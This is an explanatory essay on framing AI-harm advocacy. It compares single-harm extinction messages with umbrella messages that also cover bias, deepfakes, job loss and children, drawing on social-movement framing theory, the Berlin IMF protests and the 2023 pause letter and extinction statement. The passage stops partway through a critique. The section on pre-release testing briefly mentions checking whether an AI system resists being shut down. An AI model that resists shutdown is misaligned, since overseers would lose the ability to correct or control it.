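# Combining extinction risk with other AI harms in one message: effects on support and clarity

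## What umbrella messages about AI harm are, and how framing theory describes them

An umbrella message about artificial intelligence (AI) presents several AI harms as parts of one problem, while a single-harm message covers only one harm. Anyone who campaigns for limits on AI must choose one of these approaches, or something in between, each time they write a leaflet, speech or open letter.

The gravest of the harms is the subject of the extinction claim, which holds that AI could kill everyone or permanently end human control. Present harms are those that already occur, or that many people believe already occur. Four come up again and again:

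- Biased decisions: software that screens job applicants or borrowers treats some groups unfairly.
- Misinformation: AI makes false text, pictures and recordings cheap, including deepfakes, which imitate real people.
- Job loss: employers use AI for work that they used to pay people to do.
- Harm to children: chatbots draw young users into dependence or encourage them to hurt themselves.

Suppose an advocate has half a minute at a town meeting. Here is an invented message that names extinction alone:

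> AI companies are trying to build machines smarter than all of us, and nobody knows how to control them. They could kill everyone on Earth. Congress should ban these machines until scientists agree they are safe. We won't get a second chance, so call your representative this week.

And here is an invented message that lists five harms:

> AI software unfairly denies people jobs and loans. AI floods the internet with fakes, takes people's work and harms children, and one day it could kill us all. Congress should make AI companies pay for the damage they do. Your family is already living with this, so call your representative this week.

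The two messages take about as long to say, and both end by asking for the same phone call. Sociologists who study protest movements have terms for the differences in what comes before that request.

### What a frame is

The sociologist Erving Goffman gave the word "frame" its usual meaning in 1974. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) quotes his description of frames as "schemata of interpretation" with which people "locate, perceive, identify, and label" what happens around them. For example, three customers might get the same letter from a bank saying that its software has refused them a loan. One could see a glitch, another discrimination, and the third a machine making a decision that a person used to make.

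For Goffman, a frame is mostly something people bring to events. Robert Benford and David Snow treated frames as something activists make deliberately, in competition with opponents, the press and each other. Activists simplify part of the world to win over potential supporters, gain bystanders' goodwill and discourage opponents. Applied to AI, a frame is a way of presenting an issue that defines the problem, assigns blame and proposes what should be done.

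A frame is broader than any one message, since campaigners can write many leaflets within the same frame. The five-harm message lists five harms, but whether a listener sees them as one problem depends on a frame that the message barely describes. Sociologists have described four ways of fitting a frame to an audience (bridging, amplification, extension and transformation). They use "frame resonance" to mean the degree to which people find a frame believable and relevant to their lives.

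### The three framing tasks

Snow and Benford (1988) divided framing into three tasks. Diagnostic framing identifies a problem and its cause or culprit. Prognostic framing proposes a remedy and a way to achieve it. Motivational framing gives people a reason to act. Ketelaars (2016), in *What strikes the responsive chord*, adds that diagnosis and prognosis build agreement among possible supporters, while motivational framing moves people to act, which many who agree with a cause do not do.

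In the extinction message, the diagnosis is simply that companies are building something nobody can control, and that it could kill everyone. The five-harm message also blames the companies, but a bank chose to use the biased software, a swindler made the fake video, and an employer cut the jobs. A listener could agree that all five things are bad and still blame different parties for them.

Groups that focus on one danger can still disagree about what is to blame for it. Benford studied the American nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s, whose groups all feared the same weapons. Benford and Snow recount that these groups argued bitterly over whether the main cause was the defence industry, capitalism, runaway technology, moral decline, an outdated world order, or one or both of the superpowers. An advocate who talks only about extinction could face a similar dispute over whether to blame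 AI companies, their investors, governments or the race with China.

Benford and Snow report some research suggesting that the diagnosis of a problem narrows the range of solutions that seem reasonable, though they treat the matter as unsettled. The invented messages fit this pattern. If nobody can control a machine smarter than us, a ban on building one is the natural remedy, but it would do nothing about the loan software a bank already runs. Making companies pay for damage suits bias, fakes, harm to children and, less easily, lost jobs. It does not suit extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. The writer of an umbrella message therefore has to find a remedy general enough to cover every harm or ask for several remedies at once.

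Benford found that disarmament activists gave people four kinds of reasons to act: how severe the threat was, how urgent it was, how much good their action could do (efficacy), and why it was their duty (propriety). The extinction message emphasizes severity and urgency, while the five-harm message emphasizes nearness, the idea that the harm has already reached your family. Neither gives any reason to think that a phone call would work, but an advocate could add one to either message in a sentence.

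Real umbrella messages can be lopsided in a similar way. Gerhards and Rucht (1991), in *Mesomobilization Contexts*, analysed the leaflets behind two mass demonstrations in West Berlin, against a visit by Ronald Reagan in 1987 and against a congress of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in 1988. The 1988 leaflet blamed Third World debt, hunger, ecological damage, weapons exports, unemployment at home and the burdens on women on a single cause, an exploitative world economic order. Gerhards and Rucht found that both leaflets had an elaborate diagnosis but vague demands, with no account of how to achieve them and no explicit motivational framing. They assumed that the lack of motivational framing lost the campaigns some support. Even so, about 50,000 people marched in 1987 and some 80,000 in 1988. One likely reason is that well over a hundred organisations had signed each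 leaflet and could motivate their own members, which is help that an advocate alone at a town meeting doesn't have.

### Broad coalitions and broad messages

A broad message, which covers many issues, is different from a broad coalition, in which many groups support the same message. The two are easy to confuse in the Berlin protests, which had both a wide alliance and a long list of grievances. But a wide alliance can make one narrow demand, and a single organisation can publish a list of thirty.

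In October 2025, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which comes close to combining a wide alliance with a narrow demand. Signatories ask only for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably, and strong public support. Superintelligence here means AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, reported that the signatories included a British prince and Donald Trump's former chief strategist. The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. By July 2026, the statement had 71,390 signatures.

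The statement is a mixed case, because a paragraph of context above the demand mentions economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and civil liberties, national security and possible extinction. It therefore has a broad range of signatories, a fairly broad diagnosis and a narrow remedy. People who signed because they were worried about jobs endorsed the same sentence as those worried about extinction.

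*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) covers many AI issues and has a wide range of endorsers, including Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals and the American Federation of Teachers. Its 33 principles, grouped under five headings, address off-switches, monopolies, chatbots that foster attachment in children, data privacy and criminal penalties for executives, among other topics. One principle would prohibit superintelligence on much the same terms as the 2025 statement. The word "extinction" does not appear in the preamble or the principles. One endorser, the Project Liberty Institute, signed with a note that some provisions on liability and competition would need more elaboration. This reservation is mild, but it illustrates a drawback of longer messages, since each added demand is something else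 a partner might hesitate over.

Distinguishing a coalition from its message is important for interpreting the evidence. The long and varied list of signatures on the superintelligence statement shows that people with very different politics can accept one demand, but it is weak evidence that an audience responds better to five harms than to one. Famous signatories may also persuade people regardless of what the text says.

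### What a message can change

Asking whether either invented message "works" is too vague, because a message can succeed in some ways and fail in others. Researchers and campaigners look at six outcomes.

| Outcome | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Agreement | Whether people accept the claim |
| Perceived severity | How bad they think the harm is or would be |
| Salience | How high they rank the issue among those that matter to them |
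| Policy support | Whether they favour a particular law or rule |
| Willingness to act | Whether they would call, sign, donate, march or change their vote over it |
| Message clarity | How well they can restate the main claim and what the message asks for |

Agreement is the easiest of these to poll and probably the easiest to overinterpret. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 US voters in which 70% agreed with the statement, and a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates in which about 40% did. These results don't measure salience, despite the word "priority", because a respondent can call twenty different things a priority. To measure salience,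 a pollster has to make people rank AI against other concerns, such as prices and health care.

For the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), pollsters asked 1,004 likely US voters to choose between opposing statements, so respondents could not agree with everything. The poll found that 73% wanted children protected from manipulative AI, 72% wanted companies to be legally responsible for harms, and 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone proves it safe. The institute campaigns for all three, so its wording calls for some caution. Even at face value, the results give an advocate with time for only one cause very little help in choosing, because the most popular is only four points ahead of the least popular.

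A poll like this measures current opinion. To measure a message's effect, researchers must compare people who saw different messages, or the same people before and after seeing one. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a before-and-after experiment. Participants rated their agreement with statements of concern about humans losing control to AI, received the experimental material, and then rated a second set of statements on the same theme. The researchers changed the statements to avoid repetition, so the two sets have to be equally easy to agree with. Otherwise, a difference in wording will look like a change of opinion. The researchers also asked about responsibility for harms, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society, which lets them detect whether opinion shifts on one theme but not another.

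Measuring a message's clarity takes a different sort of question, because people can't show that they understood by ticking a box. The direct way is to ask them to write, in their own words, what the speaker claimed and what the speaker wanted, and to score the two answers separately. Someone who heard the five-harm message might write that AI is doing a lot of damage and companies should behave better. That person has picked up the general tone but missed extinction and remembered only part of the request. They might still agree with the whole message, so a high agreement score doesn't show that the message was clear.

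Outcomes can also move in opposite directions. Benford found that when disarmament activists stressed how severe and urgent the nuclear threat was, they came to feel less able to do anything about it. People with a lower sense of efficacy have less reason to act. The activists got around this by arguing that people have a duty to protest whether or not it works. Benford observed the drop in efficacy among the activists themselves, so it is only suggestive about listeners. Still, someone could easily leave the town meeting more frightened of AI and less inclined to pick up the phone.

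### Two expectations about breadth

Sociologists have given reasons why naming more harms might help a campaign and why it might hurt one. It might help by reaching more people, since parents may respond to harms to children, workers to job losses, and civil rights groups to bias. Gerhards and Rucht hypothesised in 1992 that the more problems a frame covers, the wider the range of social groups campaigners can address with it, and the greater its power to mobilise.

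The opposing expectation is that adding more harms makes the claim less clear. Gerhards and Rucht themselves acknowledged in their 1991 paper that too wide a range of problems could overextend a frame. A listener with thirty seconds of attention may remember only the harm they already knew about. Another concern is the dilution effect from the psychology of judgement, in which adding weak items to strong ones weakens the overall impression.

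The Berlin protests cannot settle the matter, because both campaigns drew crowds and there is no failed campaign to compare them with. The 1988 leaflet covered a wider range of problems, yet slightly fewer groups signed it, 133 compared with 140. Gerhards and Rucht argued that this was still the greater success, because the IMF was a less familiar target than Reagan. They may well be right, but two cases are too few to test the claim. They also thought that both leaflets reached mainly the political left, because both drew on left-wing theories of the world. Adding problems had widened the appeal within the left but not much beyond it.

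Both expectations could also be correct. An umbrella message could win more agreement than a single-harm message while leaving fewer people able to say what the request was.

Gerhards and Rucht wrote that their hypothesis holds only to the extent that campaigners can plausibly connect the problems. The Berlin organisers used a theory of the world economy to connect theirs. For AI, an advocate might say that the same few companies release systems they do not understand, and that unfair loan refusals and human extinction both result from this habit, on different scales. Some listeners will find that connection obvious, while others will see two unrelated claims and think the one about extinction sounds like fiction.

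## Four ways to connect AI harms in a message

An advocate who wants listeners to see unfair loan refusals and human extinction as one problem has to make the connection for them. *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Rochford and colleagues, 1986) draws on fieldwork with two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighbourhood movements. It identifies four processes by which organisers fit their own view of a problem to the views of people they hope to recruit: frame bridging, frame amplification, frame extension and frame transformation. They require very different amounts of change from the movement and from its audience.

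Suppose a small group wants a ban on AI that nobody could control, and a union branch has offered it two minutes at a monthly meeting. The branch's members work in a warehouse and its offices, and their employer is about to bring in sorting robots and billing software. They worry about their jobs, and few of them have thought about extinction. The four messages below are invented, and the italics mark what each process adds.

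### Bridging

In frame bridging, organisers link frames that are compatible but whose supporters have had nothing to do with each other. The group might tell the union:

> You want a say before your employer brings in machines that could take your jobs, and we want one before AI companies build machines that could escape everyone's control. *In both cases, somebody else decides and we live with the result.* We can each keep running our own campaign, but we'd like you to sign our letter asking Congress to ban superintelligence until scientists agree it's safe.

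Neither side changes its programme. The group takes no position on warehouse robots, and the union can sign the letter without making AI control one of its own causes. They add only a sentence about who gets to decide. This relies on members already resenting their lack of a say and being at least willing to believe that uncontrollable AI is possible. If they think of it as something out of films, they won't connect it to their own lack of a say.

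Bridging also fails when two frames look compatible but aren't. A union might welcome robots as long as its members get shorter hours and a share of the profits. A ban on powerful machines could then deny them something they want.

Benford and Snow suspect that bridging is among the most common framing strategies, although they say researchers have rarely studied it systematically. One of their examples is the Catholic liturgical movement, which worked through Catholic academics to reach clergy and lay professionals. An AI group might similarly have more success working through a union's own health and safety committee than through a visiting speaker.

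### Amplification

Frame amplification means stressing or sharpening a value or belief that the audience already holds. Slogans often do this, as with "Homeless, Not Helpless". For the union, the group could start from a rule that every member knows:

> *Every conveyor in this warehouse has a stop button that any of you can press. People got hurt before you won that rule.* AI companies are trying to build machines smarter than all of us, and they can't tell you how they'd stop one. Ask Congress to ban those machines until the companies can.

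This message never mentions automation. The group wrote it for people with a different worry, but it still covers only one harm. Amplification is the only one of the four processes that doesn't need a second harm. Benford and Snow think it matters most for movements whose beliefs clash with the values of the society around them, and for movements that depend on supporters quite unlike the people who stand to benefit. A group whose main claim sounds outlandish is in a milder version of the first position, but a stop button doesn't sound outlandish at all.

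The audience has to hold the value and also accept that it applies. People may firmly believe in stop buttons and still doubt that anyone will build a machine that ignores one. Past experience can also turn people against a value. Benford and Snow cite research by Heitlinger on the Czech Republic in the 1990s, where many women rejected the goal of equality itself. Under state socialism they had to do both paid work and housework, and the state had chosen the paid work for them. Similarly, praising safety rules may not persuade workers in a warehouse that the safety inspector never visits. Some workers may also ask what the message has to do with their jobs.

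### Extension

In frame extension, a movement widens its own stated concerns to include issues that it presumes will matter to possible recruits. The group would now take up the union's cause as well as its own:

> We started out because we were afraid of losing control of AI. *We've come to think you're right about automation too, and we'll campaign for your right to bargain over it.* Please ask Congress to ban superintelligence until scientists agree it's safe, *and to make employers negotiate with you before they replace anyone with AI.*

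Members can like the first half of this offer without already having an opinion about superintelligence. They only have to think that automation threatens them and that the group means what it says. But the group now has a new policy and a new promise to keep, and the message ends with two requests.

Extension can fail immediately if union members doubt the promise. They may wonder why people who have never stood on a picket line are suddenly interested in bargaining rights. Benford and Snow list consistency between an organisation's words and actions as one source of a frame's credibility, so a group that extends its frame and then lobbies only for its original cause would probably lose the union's trust. Other failures occur inside the movement and take longer to appear.

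### Transformation

Frame transformation replaces an audience's old understanding of something with a new one:

> You probably think of AI as the next machine your employer will buy. *The companies building it want AI that can do every job, including your manager's and the owner's. If they succeed, there will be no person in charge to bargain with.* Ask Congress to ban superintelligence while people still make the decisions.

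The group's own programme stays the same, but the message presents job loss as an early sign of losing control of AI. Members have to change how they see their own situation. They need not believe much beforehand, but they must trust the speaker, who is telling them that they have misread it. Some will take this to mean that their jobs are a side issue.

Transformation takes evidence and, usually, time. Benford and Snow found few studies of it. They single out White's account of a Black feminist collective that set out to overturn racist and sexist myths about rape. The collective used FBI statistics and social science research to make its account credible. There are no comparable statistics for human extinction because it hasn't happened, so advocates who want to transform people's view of AI have to rely on argument, expert opinion and smaller incidents.

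### The processes in AI campaigns of 2025 and 2026

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence is mostly bridging. It makes a single demand and gives a range of reasons for it, so people worried about jobs could sign without the institute first adopting a labour programme.

The same statement also contains some amplification. One of its conditions for lifting the prohibition is strong public support. Many people already believe the public should have a say in much smaller matters, such as where a new road goes, and the condition appeals to that belief.

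*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* looks more like extension, though which principles count as the extension depends on the endorser. For a group formed to prevent extinction, the added concerns are monopolies and data privacy, while for the American Federation of Teachers the addition is the prohibition on superintelligence. The match is imperfect because extension describes one organisation broadening its own programme, and organisations can endorse a joint text without taking on all of it. The Future of Life Institute may be a clearer example, since it campaigns on child safety and company liability as well as superintelligence.

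The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is enough to illustrate transformation. The word "anyone" implies that the danger is the same whoever builds the AI, so readers can't take comfort in the right country or company getting there first. A reader who accepts the title does more than add AI to a list of worries. They give up the common assumption that the danger of a powerful weapon or invention depends on who has it.

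### How the Berlin groups made their connections

The best-known argument for breadth comes from Gerhards and Rucht. In 1992, drawing on the two West Berlin campaigns, they hypothesised that a frame covering more problems can mobilise more groups. As Benford and Snow quote it, the hypothesis holds only if the problems can be "plausibly connected to one another".

The 1991 paper by Gerhards and Rucht shows who did the connecting. Four people, chosen to represent roughly the political range of the campaign, drafted the central leaflet for 1988 and sent it round the other groups. Many of those groups then wrote leaflets of their own, in which they explained to their own supporters why a banking conference was any of their business. Gerhards and Rucht sorted these into classes, picked one at random from each of five, and looked for the phrases that made the link:

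- Peace groups argued that injustice destabilises the world and ends in war.
- Ecology groups pointed to large projects, paid for by the World Bank and the IMF, that destroyed tropical rainforest.
- Women's groups argued that austerity in poor countries fell hardest on women, who had to keep their families alive and sometimes turned to prostitution.
- Neighbourhood groups complained that police would close streets and interrupt the subway to protect the visiting bankers.
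- Unions traced a chain from devalued currencies in poor countries, to fewer imports from rich ones, to lost production and jobs at home.

The neighbourhood link is weak as an economic argument, but any resident could check it by trying to catch a train. The union link is the most relevant to AI, and it leads through several steps to the members' own jobs.

This division of labour complicates the case for umbrella messages. The central leaflet covered all the issues and mainly served to bring organisations together. A union member could read a leaflet about wages and unemployment without having to think about rainforests. An AI coalition could do the same, with one broad text for organisations to sign and a narrower message for each organisation's members.

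It is also hard to tell how much the frame contributed to the Berlin turnout. Delegates from about 40 groups had been meeting regularly for years, and 50 of the groups that supported the 1987 demonstration had also supported one against Reagan in 1982. When the IMF and World Bank met in Washington in September 1989, about 50 people attended a parallel meeting in a church, and some militant environmentalists held a blockade that, by agreement with the police, lasted no more than four minutes. The institutions were the same, but few groups in Washington opposed them. Berlin's existing network could explain much of the difference in turnout.

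In *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective*, Benford (1997) raised the same problem about the whole field, which he had helped to found. Researchers tended to start with a successful mobilisation and work backwards to the frame its activists had used. They had hardly studied frames that failed, and he thought they had not shown that frames affect mobilisation at all.

Some other work favours breadth. Benford and Snow report that Walsh and colleagues studied local fights over waste incinerators and concluded that framing a protest early on for a wider public, for instance around recycling instead of keeping the plant out of one neighbourhood, may matter more to the outcome than how well organised or discontented the community is. But recycling is an unusually convenient theme, because it gives more people a reason to care and also offers another way to deal with the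 waste.

### Can one cause connect extinction, bias and job loss?

The Berlin organisers blamed the world economic order for all the problems they raised. Advocates could trace AI harms to one of several common causes, but each explains some harms better than others.

| Proposed link | Extinction | Biased decisions | Job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers answer to nobody | Good fit, since developers choose what to build | Partial fit, since a bank or employer chose to use the software | Poor fit, since the employer makes the cuts |
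| Companies deploy AI without proper testing | Partial fit, since a dangerous system could do harm before release | Good fit, since a test can compare how software treats similar applicants | No fit, since a well-tested system replaces workers more reliably |
| Companies race to beat rivals and cut costs | Good fit, since a race leaves less time for safety | Partial fit, since haste explains some bias but old, skewed data explains more | Good fit, since wages are a cost |
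| People hand control to machines | Good fit, since this is the danger itself | Partial fit, since human loan officers can be biased too | Partial fit, since much of the lost work involves little control |

Job loss is the hardest harm to connect to the others. Bias is a defect and extinction would be a catastrophic one, so advocates can attribute both to companies releasing systems they don't understand. But when software replaces a billing clerk, it usually does so because it works. A union member could fairly object that no amount of care by the developer would have saved the clerk's job.

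The race for profit covers all three harms best, but it resembles the theory behind the 1988 leaflet, which Gerhards and Rucht thought had confined that campaign's appeal to the left. It is also rather abstract. Ketelaars found that frames resonated more with protest participants when they touched on everyday life and blamed a specific person or organisation rather than a general actor or an intangible cause. People at a protest are already interested, so a less committed audience may respond differently. Still, the finding suggests a trade-off between breadth and resonance, because a cause broad enough to explain extinction, bias and redundancy together is unlikely to be a specific person or organisation.

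Naming a culprit doesn't guarantee that people will be angry with it. Benford and Snow describe research by Klandermans and colleagues on Dutch farmers, who blamed the European Union for their troubles but were angry with the Dutch government or with politics in general. Warehouse workers might likewise accept that AI companies are behind the robots but stay angry with the manager who ordered the machines.

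A list of harms can also appear to contradict itself. The complaint about bias is often that AI is bad at its job, while the extinction claim depends on AI becoming extremely good at almost everything. Someone who hears both in thirty seconds may wonder how a program that can't assess a loan application properly could overpower humanity. An advocate can answer that these are different systems, or that in both cases the makers can't predict what their product will do, but explaining this takes time. Benford and Snow suggest that visible contradictions between a movement's claims weaken its frame, though they note that researchers had done little to test this.

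The condition does not require convincing everyone. Benford and Snow similarly say that evidence has to be believable to some segment of the people a movement wants to reach. By that standard, pairs of AI harms connect fairly well. A message can link extinction with bias through untested systems, and extinction with job loss through the ambition to build machines that can do all human work. Connecting all three takes either a vaguer link or a longer explanation. For the union meeting, the group would probably do better to leave bias out.

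### What goes wrong when a movement widens its concerns

Most recorded problems with extension concern the movement itself. Benford and Snow describe several, all from case studies. Case studies show that a problem can happen but give little idea of how often it does.

Extension can cause internal conflict. McCallion and Maines (1999) found that it set off disputes in the Catholic liturgical movement, and Benford had reported the same of disarmament groups. The disputes concerned ideological purity, efficiency and turf. All three could arise in an AI group that takes up automation. Some members might say that bargaining rights are a distraction from preventing human extinction. Others might ask who would do the extra work if the group has a small staff with no knowledge of labour law. Labour organisations that have campaigned on automation for years might not welcome newcomers with a different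 priority and better access to the press.

Benford and Snow conclude from Babb's (1996) study of the American labour movement that supporters can also extend a movement's frame themselves, and that the movement may become unstable if the result is "unpalatable to movement leaders". Babb studied the years 1866 to 1886, when many of the movement's supporters took up greenbackism, a programme for government paper money. According to *Soc 924*, a reading list for a sociology course, greenbackism appealed to members suffering from unemployment and fitted the movement's broader belief in the rights of producers.

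This could happen to an AI group soon after a successful meeting. Suppose two hundred warehouse workers join, most of them because of the robots, and at the next annual meeting they propose that the group oppose all workplace automation. If the founders think ordinary automation is harmless or even good, they can either accept a policy they don't believe in or vote down the people they worked hard to recruit.

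Outside institutions can also push a group to add issues to its message. Cornfield and Fletcher (1998) examined the American Federation of Labor up to 1955 and concluded that institutional actors in the market and in politics seemed to "constrain and compel" it to extend its frame. An AI group could face the same pressure from a senator who will sponsor its bill only if it includes a section on children, or from a foundation that funds work on jobs. Each addition may be sensible, but after several, the group's list of concerns reflects its sponsors' priorities more than any view of how AI does harm, and its speakers will find it harder to explain why the items belong together.

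### How added harms multiply the request

The extension message to the union ends with two requests because a ban on superintelligence would do nothing about sorting robots. Each harm an advocate adds tends to bring its own request, such as audits of hiring and lending software for bias, labels or penalties for deepfakes, and age limits for harm to children. A message about extinction, jobs, bias, deepfakes and children could therefore carry five requests. If people can reasonably blame either the company that made the AI or the business that uses it, and each needs its own rule, the message would carry ten requests, which is more than union members would remember after a meeting.

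The two Berlin leaflets, which Gerhards and Rucht reprint in translation, suggest that the number of separate causes matters more than the number of harms. The 1987 leaflet covered a narrower range of problems, but it made four demands about weapons and four about American intervention abroad, then listed hopes for Berlin. The 1988 leaflet listed more problems, but its demands centred on writing off debts. The organisers wanted an international conference to settle the terms, with payments suspended until it finished. They also asked for disarmament and a new world economic order, but a reader could tell that debt cancellation was the main demand.

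Naming a shared cause also has a drawback. Gerhards and Rucht note that because the 1988 leaflet traced every problem to the world economy, none of the problems could be solved for good without changing it. An AI message that blames the race for profit would have the same drawback. "End the race" is short and easy to repeat, but a listener wouldn't know what to say to a member of Congress about it.

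People who campaign against a single harm may also disagree about what to ask for. Benford and Snow cite Haines's study of the American movement against the death penalty, in which some campaigners wanted to abolish executions while lawyers concentrated on saving one client at a time. People who agree that AI could cause extinction may disagree over whether to ask for a ban, a treaty or more safety research. An umbrella message has these disagreements as well as those between people concerned about different harms.

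Some evidence suggests that a well-developed diagnosis and remedy help campaigns win. Cress and Snow (2000) compared fifteen organisations of homeless people in eight American cities and found six different combinations of conditions that led to results. Robust diagnostic or prognostic frames recurred most consistently across the six. Benford and Snow call this suggestive, since it is one study. Ketelaars et al. (2017), in *Protesters on message*, reason that protesters who share their organisers' concerns send a clearer and stronger signal to decision makers. If half of the people in a march want bargaining rights and the other half want superintelligence banned, a politician can satisfy one half and hope that the other stops protesting.

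The usual reply is that one policy can address several harms. Testing before release is the obvious example. Testers could check whether a system treated similar loan applicants alike, whether it would imitate a real person's voice, how it talked to a distressed fourteen-year-old, and whether it helped users build weapons or resisted being shut down. An advocate could name four harms and still end with one demand, "make them test it first." That is short enough to remember, and people already accept a similar rule for medicines and aircraft.

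Some of the difficulty remains in deciding what the tests should require. A regulator can decide how large a gap between applicants is acceptable, but there is no agreed pass mark for extinction risk. Tests before release may also come too late if a system could do damage during training or while in use inside the company. Members who joined to stop superintelligence may see testing as a retreat from the ban they wanted, which would reopen the argument about purity.

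Testing also doesn't address the union's concern about jobs, because a sorting robot can pass every safety test and still put the whole night shift out of work. A remedy based on consent would come closer, since people can refuse consent for any reason, including to protect their jobs. The 2025 superintelligence statement contains a version of this remedy. Its condition of scientific consensus on safety addresses the fear of extinction, while its condition of strong public support would give workers grounds to refuse even a perfectly safe machine. But the statement applies only to superintelligence, so the warehouse workers would still need a separate law or a good contract to deal with the robots arriving this year.

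## The 2023 pause letter and the one-sentence extinction statement

In the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, two American non-profits published open letters about AI. In March the Future of Life Institute raised several harms and asked for a pause. In May the Center for AI Safety raised only the risk of extinction and made no specific request. Together the letters are the closest thing to a public test of broad and narrow messages about AI, but they differed in so many other ways that we can conclude less from comparing them than it might seem.

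### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is about two pages long, and its best-known passage consists of four questions. Should we let machines fill our information channels with propaganda? Should we automate every job, even the fulfilling ones? Should we build nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber and replace us? Should we risk losing control of our civilization?

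The pause letter's first two questions take existing worries to an extreme. The last two amount to the extinction claim, although the letter never uses the word "extinction." It doesn't mention biased decisions or harm to children either. A sentence about power links the four questions, stating that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." This complaint that AI developers aren't accountable to anyone fits loss of control better than job loss.

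The letter's main request was for all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose one if the laboratories would not. Later in the letter, the institute also called for shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit, and for seven further measures: new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, auditing and certification, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

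The pause suits the letter's questions about replacement and loss of control, since it would have given researchers time before the next, stronger system. It does little about propaganda, because anyone could have kept using GPT-4 to write it throughout the six months. The remedies for propaganda and job loss are all in the letter's later list of policies, which is much harder to fit into a headline.

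### The twenty-two-word statement

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, is a single 22-word sentence that names the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A short preamble acknowledges that people are discussing "a broad spectrum" of AI risks and explains that speaking up about the most severe can be difficult. In Snow and Benford's terms, the sentence is half a diagnosis, because it identifies a danger but not who is responsible for it. It also proposes no remedy, so a senator who agreed with it would still not know which policies to vote for.

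Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, wanted the statement to be short so that it could unite experts who shared a general concern about powerful AI but might disagree about particular risks or how to prevent them (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). He had not wanted to push a "very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because that "dilutes the message."

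Hendrycks was talking about remedies, so his objection would not apply to a text that named five harms and proposed one remedy. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) reports remarks in which he came closer to a general case for brevity. He said that longer statements can lose their core message and that "people might object to small details."

That last worry mostly concerns signatories. Someone who dislikes one item in a long text may refuse to sign it, while a reader can dislike the item and still agree with the rest. Neither remark is about the dilution effect that psychologists test.

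### Why the laboratory heads signed the statement

Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Barto, all prominent AI researchers, signed the letter and are also listed as signatories of the statement in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the letter but had not signed the statement when it launched. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed only the statement, but the letter had some support inside the industry, including from the chief executive of Stability AI and several DeepMind research scientists. No leader from Meta had signed the statement when it came out.

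The simplest explanation for the three heads' choice is that the letter called for them to stop work on their next models, while the statement called for no action from them. Altman had complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause." Meyer pointed out that the 22-word statement hardly had more nuance, but it did drop the pause. He thought the lack of detail was a big attraction, since the sentence made the technology sound powerful without limiting what its makers could do next.

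There is also a kinder explanation, which is compatible with the first. Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously voiced their fears only in private. The Future of Life Institute believed that the laboratories would have liked a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue. If so, an executive could sincerely fear extinction and still refuse to be the only one to stop.

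The two months between the texts also mattered. In May, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met President Biden and Vice President Harris to talk about regulation, and Altman then told a Senate subcommittee that AI needed government intervention. Signing the statement at the end of the month added little to what he had already said in public. Geoffrey Hinton, perhaps the statement's most valuable scientific signatory, still worked at Google in March and, according to Meyer, was avoiding criticism of any company until he left. The center also showed its sentence to Hinton and a few other well-known experts before it reached the laboratories, so executives could see that they would be signing alongside respected people.

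None of these explanations involves the letter's mention of propaganda and jobs. The laboratory heads' signatures are good evidence that dropping a demand attracts the people it would burden, but they provide very little evidence about the effect of leaving out other harms.

### The critics of the letter

Many researchers who study present harms intensely disliked the letter, even though it mentioned misinformation and job loss. Its first footnote cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Within days, the paper's listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published a reply.

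Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes the reply at length. The four agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks, which they had proposed themselves, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations. They objected to the letter's picture of powerful digital minds and wanted attention on companies that exploit workers and concentrate power. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, attributes the harms in its summary to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems." Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have."

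Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher the letter cited, agreed with parts of it but disliked its use of her work. She had argued that existing AI could worsen dangers such as nuclear war and climate change without reaching human-level intelligence. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that citing someone only means claiming that they endorse the sentence that cites them.

The most detailed criticism was AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, from a newsletter that examines exaggerated claims about AI. It accepts that misinformation, effects on labour and safety are three of AI's main risks. It then argues that the letter picked the wrong version of each:

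- On misinformation, the letter's worry was a flood of propaganda. The newsletter's was people trusting careless output. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41 of them.
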